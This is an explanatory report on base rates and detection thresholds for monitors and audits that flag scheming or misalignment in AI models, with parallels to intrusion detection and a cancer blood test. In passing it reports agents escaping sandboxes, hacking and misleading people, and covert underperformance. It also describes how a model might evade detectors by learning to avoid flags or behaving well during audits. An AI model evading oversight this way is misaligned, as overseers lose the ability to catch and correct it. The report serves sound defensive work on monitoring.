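# Base rates and detection thresholds for flagging dangerous AI behaviour at different stages of development

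## What a flag tells you, and what "stage" means

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, check them for misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developer did not intend. Safety researchers worry most about scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals while appearing cooperative. A developer can look for it with a monitor, which scores a model's actions, reasoning or internal activity while the model works or soon after. The developer can also run an alignment audit, a structured investigation that usually combines several methods. Both can flag cases, and somebody has to decide how far to believe each flag. That depends on the detector's error rates and, at least as much, on how rare the danger was to begin with.

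Suppose a developer collects transcripts of 10,000 sessions of a model's work, and 100 of them contain dangerous behaviour. The developer's detector flags 90 of those 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless transcripts. A reviewer who opens all 585 flagged transcripts will find dangerous behaviour in 90 of them, about 15%. A table of the four possible outcomes (dangerous or harmless, flagged or not) is called a confusion matrix.

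| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 1%. The columns give the detector's own properties. Sensitivity (also called recall or true-positive rate) is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 495 of 9,900 or 5%, and specificity is one minus that, 95%. The rows give the figures the reviewer needs. Positive predictive value (PPV, or precision) is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, 15.4%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless, 99.9%.

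Trained people confuse the probability that a test flags a real case with the probability that a flagged case is real. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats the standard medical example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a population where 1% have breast cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease, but physicians asked for this figure have mistakenly given the sensitivity instead.

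Bayes' rule converts one direction into the other. Write p for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. True flags then make up a share ps of all cases and false flags a share (1 − p)f, so

PPV = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

The next table applies the formula to the detector above and to a second one with the same sensitivity but one-fiftieth the false-positive rate.

| Base rate | PPV, f = 5% | False flags per true flag, f = 5% | PPV, f = 0.1% |
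|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.06 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 0.5 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 5.5 | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 56 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 556 | 8.3% |

Neither detector changes from the top row to the bottom one. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the same calculation for software that tries to detect AI-written essays. With 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, 95% of flags are correct when half the essays are AI-written, and 16% are correct when one in a hundred is.

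Published tests tend to have base rates near the top of the table. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that have gone off course, mostly because an attacker planted instructions in the material they read. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. They expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown fraction of sessions in real use.

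A second form of the rule is easier to remember. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and a flag multiplies the odds of danger by that number. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the same 15.4%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict rare violence, shows that at a 1% base rate the ratio must reach 99 before half the flags are right. With sensitivity at 90%, that means a false-positive rate of 0.9% or less. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 0.01%, the detector could flag only one harmless transcript in about 11,000.

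Better sensitivity raises PPV only slightly. Catching all 100 dangerous transcripts would raise it from 15.4% to 16.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 26.7%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) also found that the false-positive rate matters more than sensitivity, in his case for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, cutting sensitivity to 70% lowered that share to 58%.

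He also calculated the negative predictive value, which stayed close to 1 whatever the sensitivity. A high value is weak evidence that a detector works, because with a 1% base rate, a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%. In the worked case, ten dangerous transcripts still went unflagged.

The formula also assumes that s and f stay constant as p changes. The false-positive rate is an average over the harmless cases the tester collected, and the mix of those cases can matter as much as the base rate. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

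### Thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors produce a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. A score is not a PPV, even when it is shown as a percentage. Schnell gives the example of an essay marked "98% AI-generated", where the number might be a rescaled model output or an estimated share of AI-like sentences. To turn that number into the probability that the essay came from AI, a reader needs a base rate.

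Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more sabotage but also flags more honest work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave human auditors complete records of research projects, some of which an expert had sabotaged, and asked them how likely it was that each had been sabotaged. With a threshold of 54%, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged records and flagged 31% of the honest ones. With a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% of the sabotaged records and flagged 73% of the honest ones.

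AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all such thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The auditors scored 0.59, which was not distinguishable from chance in the study.

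AUROC depends only on how dangerous cases score against harmless ones, so the base rate doesn't affect it. It also includes performance at thresholds with false-positive rates too high for practical use. The detector with the hard-negative problem above has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, yet at a 2% attack rate, and with the study's own mix of harmless sessions, it raised twelve false alerts for every true one. A reader can use AUROC to rank two detectors on the same test set, but needs the sensitivity and false-positive rate at one stated threshold, plus a base rate, to work out how likely a flag is to be correct.

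### The unit counted

The same data can give different base rates, depending on what is counted. So far the unit has been the transcript. If each of the 10,000 transcripts contains 50 actions, and each dangerous transcript contains two dangerous actions, then 200 of the 500,000 actions are dangerous, a base rate of 0.04%. If five models wrote 2,000 transcripts each, and one model wrote all the dangerous ones, then the base rate per model is 20%, and 5% of that model's transcripts are dangerous.

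Error rates also depend on the unit. If a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate per action and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of raising at least one flag on a harmless transcript of 50 actions. To flag only 5% of such transcripts, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per action. Real errors cluster, so the chance of a false flag is lower than 92%, but it is still higher than the per-action rate and rises with transcript length. Sensitivity rises too, because a transcript with two dangerous actions gives the monitor two chances to detect one. A developer that validated a detector on single actions therefore has to measure both rates again before using it on transcripts.

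The meaning of a 10% false-positive rate depends on the unit being judged, and some systems use more than one unit. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, judges each step separately but flags the whole session if it flags any step. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of agents that mislead their users, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to score every token, roughly a word fragment, and used the highest token score as the session's score. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had language models judge single chatbot responses for covert manipulation. Shenoy and colleagues used records that each cover a research project of up to two weeks.

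Scoring small units separately can also miss unusual behaviour that shows up only when the units are taken together. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes an agent that finished its task, setting a volume slider, at step 4 and then kept going with plausible confirmation steps. No single step was odd enough to be flagged, but the monitor flagged the run at step 6 because it added up the weak deviations.

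Intrusion-detection researchers had this argument decades ago. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, held that the right unit is the body of information the system uses to decide whether to raise an alarm, and that an outsider who imposes a different unit distorts the percentages. He particularly objected to quoting false alarms per day, because the figure rises with traffic even if the detector stays the same. That is a fair objection to comparing detectors by this figure, but the person who has to answer the alarms still needs it. One engineer told McHugh that the measure arose because a military customer knew roughly how many alarms an operator could handle.

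When the right base rate is missing, it is easy to mistakenly use one from another unit. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical actions before a model carries them out, computes precision at a base rate of 8%. That is the share of user queries that are malicious, which, according to a footnote, differs from the rate at which models misbehave. The benchmark treats a precision of 70% as good enough, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 27 at a base rate of 8%. If models misbehaved in one case in a thousand, the same ratio would give a precision under 3%.

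*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the fact that deployments are orders of magnitude larger than test sets. A failure with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per query has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but is close to certain to appear in a million. A developer needs one base rate to judge whether a given response is dangerous and another to judge whether its model will ever do something dangerous, and it has few comparable models from which to estimate the second.

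### Two senses of "stage"

"Stage" can mean a point in the developer's process, which runs from training to the audit before release, then internal use by the company's own staff, and finally public deployment. It can also mean how far the dangerous trait has developed, from precursors such as cheating on tasks to coherent scheming. A late-stage detector is tuned to catch fully developed dangerous behaviour, with very few false positives. An early-stage detector is tuned to catch precursors, with more false positives but fewer missed cases. In both names, "stage" refers to the trait's development, and a developer can run either detector at any point in the process.

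A model can be at an early stage in one sense and a late stage in the other. A half-trained checkpoint could in principle already scheme, and a model could be in public use for a year without doing anything worse than cheating. Serious misbehaviour has already occurred before release. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in training, evaluation or deployment that escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments), hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. But severe behaviour doesn't prove that a trait is mature, since an agent may break out of a sandbox only to finish its task. Shenoy and colleagues write that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

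The trait also does not have to develop in that order. Cheating may never lead to anything worse, and a model that schemes competently has a reason not to cheat where its developer can see. An early-stage detector provides lead time (the interval between the first alarm and the dangerous behaviour) only if the precursor comes first.

Scoring rules can count an early warning as a mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents with a hidden side task and labelled every step before the first side-task action as harmless, so a flag two steps before that action counted as a false positive. This labelling is sensible for a late-stage detector. McHugh saw the same effect in the intrusion tests, where alarms on precursor sessions that might or might not belong to an attack could raise the false-alarm rate.

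Precursors are attractive targets because they should be more common than scheming, and a higher base rate makes flags more reliable. If 10% of transcripts contain cheating, two-thirds of the flags from a detector with the worked case's error rates will be correct. Those flags identify cheating, though, and if one in fifty of the cheating cases reflected a trait that later became scheming, only a little over 1% of the flags would concern scheming.

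An audit could pair a highly specific late-stage detector with a separate, more sensitive early-stage one, but the early-stage detector might mostly add false alarms. We can't tell whether to include it until we know how often precursors lead to danger and how the harm of a missed case compares with that of a false alarm.

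## Choosing thresholds and combining two detectors

Any threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, so a developer has to compare the losses from the two mistakes. We write M for the loss from a miss and A for the loss from a false alarm, and assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

### The cost rule

Suppose a detector has scored a case, and q is the probability that the case is dangerous given that score. If the developer flags the case, the expected cost is (1 − q)A, because the flag is a mistake only when the case is harmless. If the developer leaves it alone, the expected cost is qM. Flagging is cheaper when

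q / (1 − q) > A / M.

The left side is the odds of danger after the score. Those odds equal the starting odds, p / (1 − p), times the likelihood ratio of the score. Moving the starting odds to the other side gives the rule:

flag when likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × (A / M).

At a base rate of 1%, the first factor is 99. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 9.9, so the developer should flag only scores that are at least 9.9 times as common among dangerous cases as among harmless ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the bar drops to about 0.1. The developer should then flag even scores that are more common among harmless cases, unless they are more than about ten times as common.

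With a threshold that low, even a good detector may not reduce the number of transcripts worth opening. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the detector left 9,415 unflagged, and 10 of those were dangerous, so the odds that an unflagged transcript was dangerous were about 1 to 940. If missing a dangerous transcript is 1,000 times as bad as opening a harmless one, reviewers should open all the unflagged transcripts too. The detector is then useful only for deciding which transcripts to read first.

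In terms of probability, the same rule is to flag when q exceeds A / (A + M). This threshold is 9.1% if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as bad. A detector can therefore be worth having even if nine in ten of its flags are wrong (a positive predictive value of 10%), as long as misses are bad enough compared with false alarms.

The rule applies to the likelihood ratio at each individual score, which can differ from the average ratio for all scores above the threshold. For the human auditors tested by Shenoy and colleagues, scores above the 54% threshold had an average ratio of 1.6. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised sensitivity by 31 percentage points and the false positive rate by 42, so scores between the two thresholds had a ratio of only 0.74, which is slight evidence of honesty. This ratio is the slope of the receiver operating characteristic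 curve, and a developer should keep lowering the threshold while the slope stays above the rule's minimum.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. Suppose that, measured in hours of a reviewer's time, a miss does 1,000 units of harm, an unnecessary review does 1 and an unnecessary halt to a training run does 100. With a 1% base rate, a review is justified when the likelihood ratio is above about 0.1, and a halt when it is above 9.9. A detector used for both therefore needs two thresholds, one about 100 times the other.

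These figures are invented, and people who disagree about the harm of scheming could easily disagree about M by a factor of a hundred. The rule is still useful because anyone can work backwards from a threshold to the judgement it implies. A developer that halts a run only when it is 90% sure of danger is acting as though a false halt were nine times as bad as a miss, and it may not agree with that ratio once it sees it.

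Correct decisions also have downsides, and a true flag doesn't always prevent the harm, so M should be the harm that a flag averts. If reviewers recognise danger in only half of the dangerous transcripts they open, a flag averts half as much harm and the bar doubles. Uncertainty about the base rate matters as much as uncertainty about how bad each kind of error is, because for rare dangers a base rate ten times lower raises the bar about tenfold.

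### Alarms and the people who answer them

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on how many others come with it. This point was central to the early argument about base rates in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which Axelsson (1999) presented as a correction to earlier thinking about what limits a detector. In a fuller version published the next year, Axelsson imagined a site with one security officer, who probably had other duties. If the detector judged the site's log records in groups of ten, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the officer about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of the alarms would be right.

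By the cost rule, those alarms are worth answering if a miss is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true of a break-in. Axelsson objected that the officer would stop answering them. He cited research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which seemed to indicate that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He also repeated old security lore that a burglar should try an alarmed building during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

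If the officer checks one alarm in ten, a detector with perfect sensitivity has an effective sensitivity of 10%. A developer choosing a threshold should therefore estimate how many flags its reviewers will read carefully, as well as how many hours each one takes. There is little evidence for the size of this effect. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had tested it experimentally with intrusion alarms, and he inferred his 50% figure from quite different workplaces.

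He also compared the false-positive rate his site needed with published test results, and the rates for several systems were ten to a thousand times too high. The results divided roughly by method. The best signature detectors, which search for known attack patterns, came close to the requirement. Anomaly detectors flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, so they can catch new kinds of attack, but most had far too many false alarms.

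That division resembles the one between late-stage and early-stage detectors. Researchers proposed combining the two methods as early as 1988. Axelsson listed as an open question how to combine security measures without lowering the protection that each gives alone. Whether protection drops depends on how the developer combines the flags.

### Requiring both flags or accepting either

Suppose 20 of 1,000 training runs turn dangerous. An early-stage detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so it flags 14 of the dangerous runs and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A late-stage detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 18 dangerous runs and about 5 harmless ones. All four rates are per run.

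Assume that the detectors' errors are conditionally independent. This means that among dangerous runs, a flag from one detector doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other, and that the same is true among harmless runs. The probabilities then multiply. If the developer acts only when both detectors fire, the combined rates are

s = s₁s₂ and f = f₁f₂.

If it acts when either fires, they are

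s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) and f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

| Rule | Dangerous runs caught | Dangerous runs missed | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detector alone | 14 | 6 | 98 | 12.5% |
| Late detector alone | 18 | 2 | 4.9 | 78.6% |
| Both must fire | 12.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 96.3% |
| Either may fire | 19.4 | 0.6 | 102.4 | 15.9% |

Requiring both flags almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses more dangerous runs than either detector does alone. If the late detector is expensive to operate, a developer might still run the early one first and send only its 112 flagged runs to the late one. The early detector would then screen out 5.4 dangerous runs that the late one would have flagged.

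Flagging a run when either detector flags it cuts the misses from 2 to 0.6. Compared with the late detector alone, this catches 1.4 more dangerous runs and adds 97.5 false flags, or about 70 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if a flag leads to a quick check that is a thousandth as bad as a miss, but not if it leads to a halt that is a tenth as bad.

Neither rule distinguishes which detector fired, so sorting the runs by the exact combination of flags gives a more useful table.

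| Flags | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Chance that the run is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12.6 | 0.5 | 96% |
| Late only | 5.4 | 4.4 | 55% |
| Early only | 1.4 | 97.5 | 1.4% |
| Neither | 0.6 | 877.6 | 0.07% |

A run that only the early detector flags has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, which is lower than the 2% base rate. The early flag multiplies the odds by 7, but the absence of a late flag divides them by about 10. Halting such a run because one detector fired would be a mistake under almost any plausible estimate of the harm from halting.

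Assume the same penalties as before (1,000 for a miss, 100 for a false halt, 1 for an unnecessary look) and that a look identifies only half of the dangerous runs. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is then to leave a run alone if its chance of danger is below 0.2%, look at it if the chance is between 0.2% and 16.5%, and halt it if the chance is higher. So any late flag should halt the run, an early flag alone should prompt a look, and the remaining runs should continue.

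This policy has an expected loss of about 1,890 units over the 1,000 runs, compared with 2,490 for halting on late flags and ignoring the early detector. Halting on either flag has an expected loss of about 10,800, mostly from stopping harmless runs, and halting only when both detectors fire has one of about 7,450, nearly all from misses. With the losses assigned here, the early detector is worth having if its flags lead to looks, but it greatly increases the expected loss if they lead to halts.

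### When the detectors make the same mistakes

Those figures look good because they assume that the two detectors make independent errors. Two detectors that read the same transcripts, or that a developer trained on the same labelled examples, will often fail on the same cases. In the extreme case, the early detector misses every dangerous run that the late one misses and flags every harmless run that the late one wrongly flags.

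Accepting either flag then catches 18 dangerous runs, the same number the late detector catches alone, but adds 93 false flags. Requiring both flags catches 14 dangerous runs with 4.9 false flags. The PPV is then 74%, compared with 78.6% for the late detector alone, so requiring agreement makes the flags less reliable.

Partial overlap is more likely. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between misses among dangerous runs, the chance that both detectors miss is

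m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

With miss rates of 30% and 10% and a correlation of 0.3 between misses, the pair misses 1.4 runs, more than twice the 0.6 expected if their misses were independent. If the false flags stay independent, each extra dangerous run caught comes with about 170 false flags instead of 70. A negative correlation between misses would help, since the early detector would tend to catch the runs that the late one misses. A developer can try to achieve this by building the detectors on different evidence, such as a model's actions for one and its internal activity for the other.

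Measuring the overlap requires testing both detectors on the same cases, and dangerous cases are scarce. Suppose a developer tests the pair on 20 dangerous runs and at least one detector flags each of them. If the overlap were complete, the pair would miss 10% of dangerous runs, but it would still have a 12% chance of catching all 20. The result would therefore be little evidence that the second detector helps.

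Overlap among false flags is easier to study because false flags are plentiful. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. For a pair of detectors, that analysis would show whether one kind of harmless case triggers both. The obvious candidates are the hard negatives of Abbasi and colleagues, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks.

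### Repeated looks

A developer seldom examines a training run only once. It can test each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in its training, and false flags then build up over checkpoints as they do over the actions in a transcript. If each look at a harmless run has a probability f of raising a flag, and the looks are independent, the run gets through k looks unflagged with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of at least one false flag is

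1 − (1 − f)^k.

For f = 1% and 50 checkpoints, this is about 39%.

The late detector in the example falsely flagged 0.5% of harmless runs. If 0.5% were instead its rate per checkpoint, it would flag 22% of harmless runs over 50 checkpoints, or 217 of the 980 instead of 5. To flag only 0.5% of harmless runs, it would need a rate of about 0.01% per checkpoint.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require the 1% detector to fire at two checkpoints in a row. This lowers the chance of a false alarm over 50 checkpoints from 39% to about 0.5%, as long as the errors are independent. But neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so whatever caused the first false flag will often cause the next. Waiting for a second flag also uses up lead time, which may be short.

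*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a related problem for computer networks. Hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. A developer could similarly test more often after a first early flag and halt only if the flag persists.

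### A specific test that misses early disease

In the example, the late detector had a single sensitivity, but it could be much less sensitive to a trait that has barely developed. Researchers have measured a similar gap in medicine with Galleri, a multi-cancer blood test made by GRAIL. The test looks for DNA fragments that tumours release into the blood, identifying them by chemical marks that differ between cancerous and healthy cells.

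*Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (2021) reports results from 2,823 people with cancer and 1,254 without. Specificity was 99.5%. Sensitivity depended heavily on the cancer's stage, which ranges from I (a small tumour in one organ) to IV (spread to distant parts of the body).

| Stage | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Likelihood ratio at f = 0.5% |
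|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16.8% | 14.5–19.5% | 34 |
| II | 40.4% | 36.8–44.1% | 81 |
| III | 77.0% | 73.4–80.3% | 154 |
| IV | 90.1% | 87.5–92.2% | 180 |

The test has almost exactly the same error rates on stage IV cancers as the late detector in the example, but it misses five in six stage I cancers. This is partly because early tumours release little DNA, as *Early detection of multiple cancers* notes, and partly because of the choice of threshold. *Transforming the landscape of early cancer detection using blood tests* describes high specificity as a design aim suited to screening whole populations, where almost everyone tested is healthy. The specificity figure is itself uncertain, because it rests on six false positives, according to *Understanding the Landscape of Multi-Cancer Detection Tests*, and its confidence interval allows a false-positive rate from 0.2% to 1%.

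These numbers strengthen the case for a separate early detector. Suppose that while a dangerous trait is still immature, the late detector's sensitivity is 16.8%, the same as the blood test's at stage I, instead of 90%. It then catches 3.4 of the 20 dangerous runs. The early detector catches 11.6 more, with about 8 false flags for each one instead of 70. A run that only the early detector flags now has a 10.7% chance of becoming dangerous, up from 1.4%, because the absence of a late flag is little evidence that the run is safe. The early detector is most valuable when the late one cannot yet detect the trait and the developer can still do something about it.

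Galleri's flags were right less often outside its validation study, in which 69% of participants had cancer and more than 99% of flags were right. PATHFINDER 2, a North American study of people aged 50 or older with no suspicion of cancer, found cancer in 440 of 32,007 participants within a year. HealthDay's *U.S. Study Shows Blood-Based Multicancer Early Detection Test Can ID Cancer Signals* (2026) reports a likelihood ratio of 108.9 for a positive result and 0.61 for a negative one. A positive result therefore raised a person's chance of cancer from 1.4% to 60%, while a negative one lowered it only to 0.8%.

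The same study gives a measured example of accepting either flag. The blood test found 173 of the 440 cancers, and established screening, such as mammograms, found another 91 (Swanton and Giridhar, 2026, *Evaluating the Safety, Performance, and Clinical Utility of a Multi-Cancer Early Detection*, a summary that GRAIL funded and helped to write). Together the methods found 60% of the cancers, while the blood test alone found 39%. They complement each other partly because established screening looks for a few particular cancers, whereas the blood test looks for a signal that many cancers share.

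### Did finding more cancers help?

NHS-Galleri, the first randomised trial of such a test, enrolled about 142,000 people through England's National Health Service. All of them gave blood three times, about a year apart. The laboratory tested the samples from half the participants and stored the rest. The investigators wanted to know whether testing would reduce the number of late diagnoses (stage III or IV) among 12 types of cancer that cause about two thirds of cancer deaths.

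The test's accuracy was roughly what the earlier studies suggested. Across the three rounds, it flagged 1,801 people, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 937 of them, a PPV of 52%. But sensitivity across all cancers was 30.7%, well below the validation study's 51.5%, probably because that study recruited people whose cancers doctors had already found. The false-positive rate was 0.45% per test. Over three years, 864 of roughly 71,000 people in the tested group received a false flag, or about 1.2%. This is close to the 1.3% that the formula for repeated looks gives for three independent tests, so the risk accumulated almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent.

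The trial missed its main goal. Swanton and Giridhar report 706 late-stage diagnoses in the tested group and 688 in the control group, a rate ratio of 1.03 with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.14. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, writes that the investigators had hoped for a 20% reduction. He also quotes the editorial published with the trial, which gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening.

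The results can also be read more favourably. Late-stage diagnoses were 19% higher in the tested group in the first round, but 5% and then 12% lower in the next two. Some initial rise is to be expected, because a first round of testing finds cancers that have been growing unnoticed, and this test is good at finding those already at stage III. Stage IV diagnoses were 14% lower over the whole trial. The University of Exeter's announcement, *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers*, puts more weight on the later rounds, where the reduction was over 20%.

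The stage IV result is encouraging but weak. Its confidence interval runs from 0.744 to 0.998, just below the value of 1 that would mean no effect, and Levin-Scherz describes the reduction as not statistically significant. It was a secondary outcome in a trial that failed on its primary outcome, and each round-by-round figure rests on even less data. Longer follow-up may show whether the reduction is real. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* points out that nobody yet knows whether the test saves lives. A trial designed to find out would take at least a decade.

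A detector can have a respectable PPV and find many more cases without reducing the outcome it was meant to prevent. Screening of any kind found 1,173 cancers in the trial's tested group, four times the 290 it found in the control group. An AI audit with similar results would look very successful if it reported only the number of true flags.

### Overdiagnosis

Some flags are correct but useless, as with overdiagnosis in medicine, where a test finds a real abnormality that would never have caused harm. Unlike a false positive, an overdiagnosed disease is present, and a biopsy confirms it. The patient may then be treated for a tumour that would have stayed small for the rest of their life.

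The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026) reports 3,637 cancers in the trial's tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so the test probably led to most of the 237 extra diagnoses. Doctors would have found some of these cancers later anyway (lead time), but others might never have surfaced (overdiagnosis). If the control group catches up over the next few years, the excess was mostly lead time. Any gap that remains is overdiagnosis. The article says it is not yet known whether all the cancers found would have become clinically significant.

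The AI counterpart is a precursor, such as cheating on tasks, in a model that would never have gone on to scheme. In the 1,000-run example, the early detector raised 98 flags on runs that never turned dangerous. Suppose 60 of those runs did contain cheating. Better labels or a larger training set could remove the other 38 flags, but no improvement in detecting cheating will remove these 60. To reduce them, the developer would need to learn what distinguishes cheating that leads to scheming from cheating that doesn't.

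Acting on every flag makes it harder to learn how often precursors such as cheating lead to scheming. If a developer retrains every model that cheats and never sees scheming, it can't tell whether the retraining worked or there was nothing to prevent. Unlike doctors, developers could copy the flagged checkpoint, correct one copy, and continue training the other in a sealed environment to see whether it starts scheming. This requires a second training run and carries some risk if the danger is real, and one pair of copies is little evidence of how often precursors progress. Cheating may also be worth correcting for its own sake, in which case the developer should count that benefit separately from any reduction in scheming.

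### Where the comparison with cancer fails

A model can change in response to a detector, whereas a tumour does not adapt to a blood test. Some tumours release too little DNA for Galleri to detect, but the testing does not cause this. If a developer trains a model to avoid flags, the model may learn to do so while keeping the behaviour the detector was meant to catch. A model that recognises an audit might also behave well until the audit is over.

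Concealment could reverse the pattern in the table of cancer stages, where sensitivity rises as the disease advances. A model whose scheming is well developed may be better at hiding than one that has only begun to cheat, so a late-stage detector could perform worst on the most dangerous models. Concealment would also make the two detectors' misses correlated, since a model that hides its aims from one has probably hidden them from the other.

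Intrusion detection is closer to AI in this respect, because intruders want to avoid being caught. Axelsson warned that once a company sells a detector, it cannot keep the attack signatures secret, and skilled intruders will vary their methods to get past them. In the tests he reviewed, detection rates dropped sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise to match, but he suspected this was because the testers had varied only the attacks and not the harmless background traffic.

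Cancer researchers can also confirm a flagged tumour with a biopsy, and national registries record most of the cancers that a test misses, so they can calculate the test's sensitivity for each stage. AI developers have no equivalent way to confirm scheming, and nothing close to the 2,823 confirmed cases that the cancer researchers had. They have to estimate a late-stage detector's sensitivity largely from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident.

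## Detectors tested on labelled transcripts

Most published error rates for misalignment detectors come from tests on transcripts labelled in advance. Testers collect dangerous and harmless transcripts, run the detector on all of them, and choose a threshold, preferably on separate data. They then measure the share of dangerous transcripts it flags (its sensitivity) and the share of harmless ones it flags (its false-positive rate). Many test sets contain about as many dangerous transcripts as harmless ones, so the measured precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), applies to a setting where about half of all transcripts are dangerous. To get a realistic figure, testers recalculate PPV from the same sensitivity and false-positive rate with a lower base rate.

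They could instead discard dangerous transcripts until the test set has a realistic mix, but this wastes the scarcest cases. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study of hijacked agents. For one detector at a 2% attack rate, discarding transcripts gave a confidence interval about 2.5 times as wide as reweighting did.

Reweighting doesn't help when there are too few harmless transcripts. A detector that flags none of 825 harmless transcripts could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, and at a base rate of 0.1% most of its flags would be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no false flags. The three benchmark studies below used between 825 and 2,160 harmless transcripts for their main results.

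### Hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls, such as requests to send an email or make a payment, and decide whether an attacker's planted instructions have taken over the agent. They trained most of the detectors on AgentDrift, which has 12,536 synthetic sessions, and tested them on 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions. They set each trained detector's threshold at the score that 80% of the attacks in its training data reached.

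The table shows two of these detectors and the released monitor, AlignmentCheck, which has its own decision rule. The logistic regression adds up weighted features, such as which tools the agent used and how long the session was. The GRU is a small neural network that processes the tool calls in order. The figures for a 0.1% attack rate come from the same formula.

| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV at 2% | False alerts per true one at 2% | PPV at 0.1% |
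|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 12.2 | 0.4% |
| GRU | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 3.2 | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 12.7 | 0.4% |

In 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, the logistic regression would raise about 203 alerts, 15 of them real, and the GRU would raise 58, nearly 14 of them real. The logistic regression would therefore catch about 1.8 more hijacks, but it would raise 81 extra false alerts for each one. That could still be worthwhile if an alert leads only to a brief check.

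The GRU also fell short of its target, catching 68% of attacks in new sessions when its threshold was set to catch 80%.

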